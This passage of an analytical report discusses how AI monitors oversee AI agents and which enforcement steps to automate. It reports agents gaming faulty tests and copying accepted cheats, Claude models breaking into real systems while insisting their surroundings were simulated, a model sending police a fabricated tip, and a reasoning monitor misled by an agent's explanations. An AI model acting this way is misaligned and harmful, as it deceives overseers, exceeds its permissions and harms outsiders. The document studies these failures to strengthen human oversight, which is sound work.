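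METR saw no sign that the analysts were lying, but it isn't confident it would have noticed. They also made plainer errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

METR relied on analysts of one kind, so we can't tell from its experience whether the shared model was at fault or whether another company's model would have been more critical. Hall and Thompson treat it as an open question whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

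The material a monitor reads may matter as much as how the monitor was built. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them online. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic then showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the history. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

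One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed this incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the monitor in auto mode. But the auto mode monitor would have blocked only two of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on, so withholding explanations is not enough by itself.

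Shared mistakes also make a second monitor less useful. If each of two monitors misses a share m of violations, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m).

If two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of violations get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second monitor catches 45% of what the first one misses instead of 90%.

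This favours having people check some cases, since a person is less likely to share a model's blind spots. But people don't always help where an automated monitor is weakest. For example, Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands its monitor had missed.

### How cheating spreads between agents

People copy each other's offences too, but agents that share files can copy a complete working method within minutes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

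Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions were not to tailor a program to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task could not be completed as specified. An agent could therefore pass all the visible tests only by cheating. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check marked as accepted if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then varied what agents saw alongside the cheat:

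| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| Cheat accepted, then reversed by an audit that penalised the cheater | 68% |
| Cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |
| Cheat marked as accepted, with a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| Cheat with no mark, with the same warning | 20% |

These figures come from three separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer ran on the same model as the workers but could still recognise an obvious violation, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. However, the record still showed everyone a program that passed, and 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat went on to cheat themselves.

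Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous programs of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents kept quiet, but was 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings.

Speed matters because cheating can spread. Suppose each cheat that others can see leads to three more on average. If a monitor hides a share h of cheats before others see them, each cheat leads to an average of 3(1 − h) more, and cheating dies out only if that number is below 1. The monitor therefore has to hide more than two thirds of cheats in time, which a person who reads the record the next morning can't do. This is a strong argument for automatic holds on shared work, although Vaid has not yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat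 stops the spread.

Agents are also easier to reset than people. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The influence seems to come mostly from what the agent has recently read, which an operator can erase.

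The main limitation is that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

### Seeing how an agent reasons

Developers can often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, whereas police can't read a speeding driver's thoughts. This advantage is shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. For example, it finds that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths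 problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

When an AI system does maths without written working, AI monitors and human reviewers both have less to read. This isn't misconduct, and it doesn't clearly favour either the monitors or the reviewers, but it does make the system's actions more important as evidence.

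Even extensive written reasoning can mislead people. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. An investigator would make the same mistake by accepting a human suspect's account without checking it.

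Investigators can rerun an AI system from a chosen moment with one fact changed, which gives them evidence that no court can get from a person. Anthropic did this with the break-ins. Clearer signs that the system was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence became unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had originally stopped after recognising that the system was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped by luck.

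Michigan tried to establish intent with a questionnaire that many people never saw. Rerunning an AI system with some facts changed gives much better evidence of why it acted as it did, though somebody has to choose the changes and interpret the results. That slower work suits people, and machines can run the tests.

### Harm that nobody reports

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of the pages had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

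Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police learned only then that the tip site had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police called the delay unacceptable.

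A driver who gets a wrong fine has a reason to complain, and one driver's complaint helped expose the fault in England's motorway cameras. Nobody outside Anthropic knew about this tip, so nobody could complain about it. Review after the act worked only because the company searched its own records. If the message had reached detectives, they could have spent more than two months looking for a suspect because of an invented claim, and finding the error in September would not have recovered that time.

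But faster review might not have been enough. The instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the action with these instructions could easily have allowed it. Somebody first had to write a rule against giving false information to outsiders.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The company still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This pause is sensible because it mainly hampers Anthropic's own research.

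Other discoveries came late too. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first AI-run search had missed a set of transcripts. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The attack lasted two and a half days and involved about 17,600 actions, or one every 12 seconds.

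People can't approve actions at that pace, which is probably the strongest argument for letting machines make the initial decision to stop an action. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

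### Base rates, tired reviewers and thresholds

Serious violations by AI agents are still rare among the cases that need checking. After missing the January break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe, which is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 767,000 hours, a year's work for more than 450 people.

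The first scan looked for internet access, not misconduct, so these numbers don't measure its accuracy. But they show that a reviewer of AI records, like a bank's sanctions analyst, will see almost only innocent cases. The reassuring result depends on Claude's judgement of other Claude models.

Automating the reading doesn't remove reviewer fatigue. METR's analysts turned more raw material than the investigators could read into well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was still exhausting to review. The pages were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but had to defer to the analysts to a substantial extent.

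Choosing a threshold still means trading off false alarms against misses. UK AISI adjusted a monitor for cheating several times to reduce false positives, and warns that the monitor's counts should therefore be read as lower bounds. A reported fall in violations may just mean that the monitor became less sensitive.

Thresholds can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure, as when traders rush to sell before a market halt. Vaid found a clear case of this among agents that had no cheat to copy. When told that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told. The instructions forbade cheating in both groups. People need to know the rules they will be punished under, but a developer has no duty to tell an agent exactly which tests its work must pass.

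## Which steps should be automated when one AI system monitors another?

An AI monitor can safely record what an agent does and block single actions without human approval. It can also suspend an agent briefly, as long as a person decides by a deadline whether to lift the suspension. People should decide whether to shut down a whole deployment and whether to report or penalise the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent). Only people should change the rules. These answers come from applying eight tests to each measure and weighing the benefits of human review against its drawbacks.

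### Eight tests

The first four tests concern the violation, and the other four concern the response to it.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule exact? | Software can decide whether the agent broke it | Someone has to judge, and a model may guess wrongly |
| Can anyone undo the act? | Let it run and review it later | Stop it first |
| Will the harm arrive before a person can respond? | A machine has to make the first stop | A person can make it |
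| Are real violations rare? | Most flags will probably be wrong, so keep the response mild | A flag is stronger evidence |
| Can anyone undo the penalty? | A machine may be able to impose it | A person should approve it first |
| Do mistakes fall mainly on whoever chose the monitor? | They can decide how much risk to accept | Outsiders need more protection |
| Can the people affected contest the decision? | Appeals can correct some mistakes | Someone has to check beforehand |
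| Does the reviewer know something the machine doesn't? | Review will probably help | Give the reviewer more information or skip the review |

Some violations are matters of fact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples such as an agent writing outside its permitted folder, attempting a forbidden operation or omitting a required approval code. Ordinary software can check for all of these and will give the same answer every time. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, notes that clear rules make violations easier to identify but often fail to anticipate every situation. A rule that software can apply exactly may also be a bad rule, as Robodebt's averaging rule was.

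Whether anyone can undo an action depends partly on preparation. Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in an isolated test environment as reversible. But a recent backup makes a deletion reversible, and a ten-minute delay on outgoing email gives the sender time to cancel a message. An operator who sets up backups and delays can let an agent do more without approval.

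The tests often conflict. Suppose an agent is about to send money to an unfamiliar account. The payment would be fast and hard to reverse, which favours an automatic stop, but perhaps only the user knows whether the account belongs to a new supplier. The machine should therefore hold the payment while the user decides. Most of these conflicts can be resolved the same way, with a machine imposing a short hold and a person making any lasting decision.

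### When human review is worth the cost

Suppose a monitor stops everything it flags, and the operator is considering whether to have people review the flags. Let

- F be the number of false flags, and V the number of flags that are real violations
- c be the share of false flags that reviewers clear, and w the share of real violations that they wrongly release
- h be the harm of wrongly stopping a harmless case, and H the harm of letting a violation through
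- k be the cost of reviewing one flag, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

Review is worthwhile if

cFh > wVH + (F + V)k.

The left side is the harm reviewers prevent by clearing false flags. The right side is the harm they cause by releasing real violations, plus the cost of all the reviews.

Suppose a monitor has the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode in March 2026, a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a false-negative rate of 17%. It checks 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The figure of 100 is a guess.

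| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 4,083 | 995,917 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 2% of the blocks are correct. Reviewing every block for five minutes would take about 340 hours, a day's work for more than 40 people, and would not catch the 17 dangerous actions that the monitor allowed.

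If the agent can try another way, a wrongful block might waste $1 of somebody's time. Five minutes of a reviewer's time costs $5 at $60 an hour. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, review would cost $20,400 a day to prevent $4,000 of harm, so it is better to let the wrongful blocks stand.

The result is very different if each flag leads to a ban. Suppose a wrongful ban costs a small firm $5,000, each flag hits a different firm, and a violation does $10,000 of harm. Without review, wrongful bans would cost $20 million a day. Reviewers who cleared 80% of the false flags would prevent $16 million of that. Their time would cost $20,400, and if they also mistakenly cleared 5% of the real violations, those violations would do about $41,500 of harm.

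Review is clearly worthwhile here, but even with review, the system is unacceptable because it would ban about 800 innocent firms a day, along with 79 whose agents had done something dangerous. A single flag is too little evidence for a ban, even if a reviewer checks it.

This conclusion hardly depends on the assumed base rate. If 1,000 of the actions were dangerous instead of 100, about 17% of the blocks would be correct instead of 2%. But the monitor would still block about 4,000 harmless actions, because nearly all actions are harmless in both cases.

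The quality of the reviewers matters more. With the same figures for everything else, review is worth paying for once a wrongful stop costs more than about $19. If the reviewers instead released 85% of the real violations, the break-even point would rise to about $230. Anthropic's testers would have approved roughly 85% of the actions that the monitor correctly blocked. An operator therefore needs to use planted cases to measure w, the share of real violations that reviewers release, before deciding whether to pay for review.

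The comparison also assumes that a reviewer gives the thousandth case as much attention as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates what can happen when attention declines. It used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge, and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Without fatigue, the best policy by this measure was to send people almost everything. The simulation then assumed that reviewers are perfect for 25 cases and get steadily worse after that. Under that assumption, sending them everything let through 57% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% when the monitor sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

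The direction of this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't independent evidence that they do. In a more informative 2025 experiment, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sending people selected cases improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This suggests that an operator should spend limited review hours on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm and the reviewer knows the most.

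Reviewers also need to know how much risk their organisation accepts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model judge the same 125 actions in three roles. The model labelled 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer, but only 45 as a cautious one. A model playing a role is a poor substitute for a person, but human colleagues probably also disagree because they accept different levels of risk, and more careful reading won't settle that disagreement.

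### What researchers and companies have proposed

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models in September 2026. The code takes priority over the operator's policies, which take priority over the user's preferences (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide the record of its actions from auditors. It must disclose operations with lasting effects before running them. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model needs new authorisation to continue past it. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the model would also have to treat any violation as a failure, even if it completed the task.

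The stopping condition is probably the most useful of these ideas. A trading halt ends by itself because markets should normally be open, whereas under Microsoft's rule an agent that everyone has forgotten about stops instead of running for weeks. The operator still has to choose sensible stopping points, because stopping every few minutes would produce the same stream of routine requests that people already approve without reading.

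Microsoft's code of conduct sets out how a model should behave but can't guarantee that it will, so operators still need monitors. Hennis points out that the code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. A business that uses several models therefore needs its own rules for stopping them. There is no evidence yet on how well the code works. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet training models on the code, and that a revised version, due towards the end of 2026, would guide development from 2027.

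Because people can't approve every action in a long task, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that they decide at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers would relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

This is sensible, but proving that an agent is reliable takes a lot of evidence when violations are rare. If an agent has taken n actions without a violation, and each action has the same independent risk of one, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 actions without a violation. Someone also has to check those actions properly, because a monitor that misses 17% of violations can make an agent look better than it is. A good record at editing files is also weak evidence of how the agent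 will handle payments, or how the next version of the model will behave.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simpler rule. The agent consults a person when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Operators can apply it easily, but it treats every irreversible action alike. An agent that sends 500 routine emails a day would ask for approval 500 times. It would be better for the user to approve the recipients and purpose once, and for the agent to ask again only before going beyond them.

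*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a system in which routine work continues within limits people set in advance. When an agent is unsure, its request goes to a coordinating program, which decides whether to involve a person. The program can also trigger a review when costs build up or several agents together behave strangely, since checking one action at a time might miss these problems. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says that operators can set the level of autonomy separately for each task and tool. Operators can likewise give a monitor more power over some measures than others.

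### From a log entry to a new rule

The measures below run from the mildest to the one that affects the most cases.

| Measure | Who decides first | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Log an action | Machine | Decide what to keep, for how long and who may read it |
| Block one action | Machine | Step in after repeated blocks |
| Suspend an agent's access | Machine, for a limited time | Lift or extend the suspension by a deadline |
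| Shut down a deployment | Person | Decide, after a brief automatic pause in an emergency |
| Report the operator to an authority | Person | Check the evidence and approve the report |
| Penalise the operator | Person | Hear the operator's side, then decide |
| Change the rule | Person | Decide, using tests that machines may run |

#### Logging

Software should record every action that changes something. Recording everything else could also be useful, since nobody knows in advance which detail an investigator will need, but it is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities and credit histories. They argue that keeping every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and recommend recording less detail, with more monitoring where the stakes are high.

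They also note that cybersecurity teams cut costs by logging only a sample of network traffic, such as 1 in 1,000 packets. Sampling would work badly for rare violations. In the worked example, logging 1 in 1,000 actions would capture a dangerous one about once every ten days and leave no record of the rest. It is better to save money by recording less about harmless steps, such as reading a file, than by leaving out actions that might do damage.

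Privacy is a good reason to record less. Complete logs could expose customers' finances or let an employer watch everything its staff do with an agent. Restricting who can read the logs and deleting them after a set period would reduce these risks. That period shouldn't be too short, since Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the police.

#### Blocking one action

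Automatic blocking can be justified even if 98% of a monitor's blocks are mistaken, because most of those blocks do very little harm. The argument for having a person approve blocks first is stronger when delaying the agent is dangerous, for example if it is trying to close a leaking valve. The operator should authorise such emergency actions in advance or have someone on call who can override the monitor within minutes.

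After repeated blocks, the monitor should ask the user what they wanted, for example whose files the agent may delete, instead of showing them another command to approve. The user will probably approve whatever command they are shown. People who want more automation might therefore object to ever handing control back to the user, which is a reasonable worry when the user is approving single commands.

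Computing requirements are becoming a weaker reason not to check every action. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what looked risky. That filter checks a model's text for policy violations, so the saving might be different for agents' actions.

#### Suspending an agent

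A suspension needs more evidence than a block. In the worked example, the odds that a blocked action is dangerous are 83 to 4,000, or about 1 to 48. As calculated earlier, a suspension that would cost a firm $5,000 if mistaken and prevent $10,000 of damage if correct needs odds of a real violation better than 1 to 2. The monitor therefore needs further evidence that is at least 24 times as likely if the violation is real as if it is not.

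A second check that caught 80% of real violations and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless actions would be just enough, if its mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's. Three blocks of the same action would be much weaker evidence, because the monitor may have made the same mistake three times.

The main argument for automatic suspension is speed. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A machine can also lift a suspension when the evidence is exact, such as a record that the user had approved the action. Otherwise, the decision to lift it should go to someone who isn't under pressure to finish the task.

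Stopping an agent can itself do damage, for example if it is halfway through moving a database. Engineers should therefore decide in advance where an agent can stop safely, and let it finish or reverse the current step if that is less risky than stopping immediately. If staff miss the deadline for deciding on a suspension, the agent could regain permission to read files but not to change anything until someone has reviewed the case.

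#### Shutting down a deployment

A deployment may serve thousands of customers who have done nothing wrong. If it serves 10,000 firms and each loses $50 an hour without it, a mistaken shutdown costs $500,000 an hour, which would be enough to pay many people to be on call.

Waiting for a person to decide could be disastrous if hundreds of agents are attacking someone together, as OpenAI's did in July. A monitor should therefore be able to pause the dangerous part of a deployment for a few minutes, for example by cutting off its internet access, while it alerts the people on call. A false alarm could interrupt thousands of firms at once, so the trigger should be exact, and operators should test it on past records before letting it pause anything.

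*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and attempts to reverse an agent's actions may not work. People may not be able to follow many agents working together at high speed, and some actions have no remedy. Operators should therefore practise shutdowns on the real system and check that every helper agent stops too. The Singapore Consensus recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating the agents should oversee the whole chain, even when it crosses organisations, which is a good basis for deciding who controls the emergency switch. But a shutdown can't recover stolen data, so it doesn't replace blocking dangerous actions before they run.

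#### Reporting the operator

A person should approve each report before a monitor sends it to the authorities. If the monitor in the worked example reported an operator for every block, it would send about 4,000 false reports a day, and the authorities would have trouble finding the 83 real ones. An operator also can't undo a report, since the police may already have opened a file or searched an office.

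One argument for automatic reporting is that people also make bad decisions about what to report. OpenAI's staff discussed the Tumbler Ridge user's account and did not contact the police, and a company may be reluctant to report a paying customer. An outside auditor could reduce this problem by examining cases the company chose not to report. Software could still send some notices on its own. For example, if companies had to tell a regulator about every outage longer than an hour, the notice would contain a measured fact and no accusation.

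If the company that runs a monitor can report harm to the authorities only when a court orders it to, a court may never hear about some cases, because outsiders may not know that an agent has harmed them. Some people still favor this rule because customers may avoid a service that watches them for the authorities. That is a serious concern and a good reason to limit reports to grave harm.

#### Penalising the operator

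A person should decide on fines and permanent bans after the operator has seen the evidence and had a chance to reply. If the operator is an individual, European or British law may require human involvement. The reviewer should find out what the operator did as well as what the agent did. An operator who set clear limits that the agent ignored deserves different treatment from one who switched the monitor off, and a log of the agent's actions may not show which happened.

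Speed cameras are a good argument for more automation, since small, predictable fines change how people drive. Automatic fines could also work for some AI agents. For example, a platform could charge a fixed $20 whenever an agent sends more messages than its published limit, as long as the operator receives the log and can appeal to a person. The platform should not automate fines for violations that a model has to judge, because the monitor may misread a vague instruction and fine the operator by mistake.

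A critic of automated penalties might reply that people often approve decisions without checking them, and Michigan's staff repeated the software's mistakes in thousands of fraud cases. If reviewers can't tell innocent cases planted as tests from guilty ones, the right response is to stop imposing the penalty until they can.

#### Changing the rule

People should decide on new rules because one rule change can affect more cases than any single penalty. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's rules for its models as an evolving document, with a process for changing parts of it in response to public feedback and experience with the models in use. Microsoft similarly took comments on its draft code for six weeks.

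Six weeks is a long time when agents run into new situations every day, and a model could rewrite a faulty rule in minutes. Machines can safely do much of this work by drafting a change and testing it on past cases. They could also suspend a rule when reviewers reverse too many decisions made under it, which would have stopped the removals of the Colombian police cartoon much sooner. But the monitor should keep blocking deletions of live databases while people reconsider the rule against them.

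Even drafting may give machines too much influence, because people who approve commands without reading them might do the same with new rules. But rule changes are rare enough for people to read them properly. If a change altered 1 in 1,000 decisions in the worked example, it would affect 1,000 actions a day, which would easily justify spending a week on it. Whoever proposes a change should list past decisions that would have come out differently, because people usually find it easier to spot a bad outcome in a real case than a bad clause in a rule.
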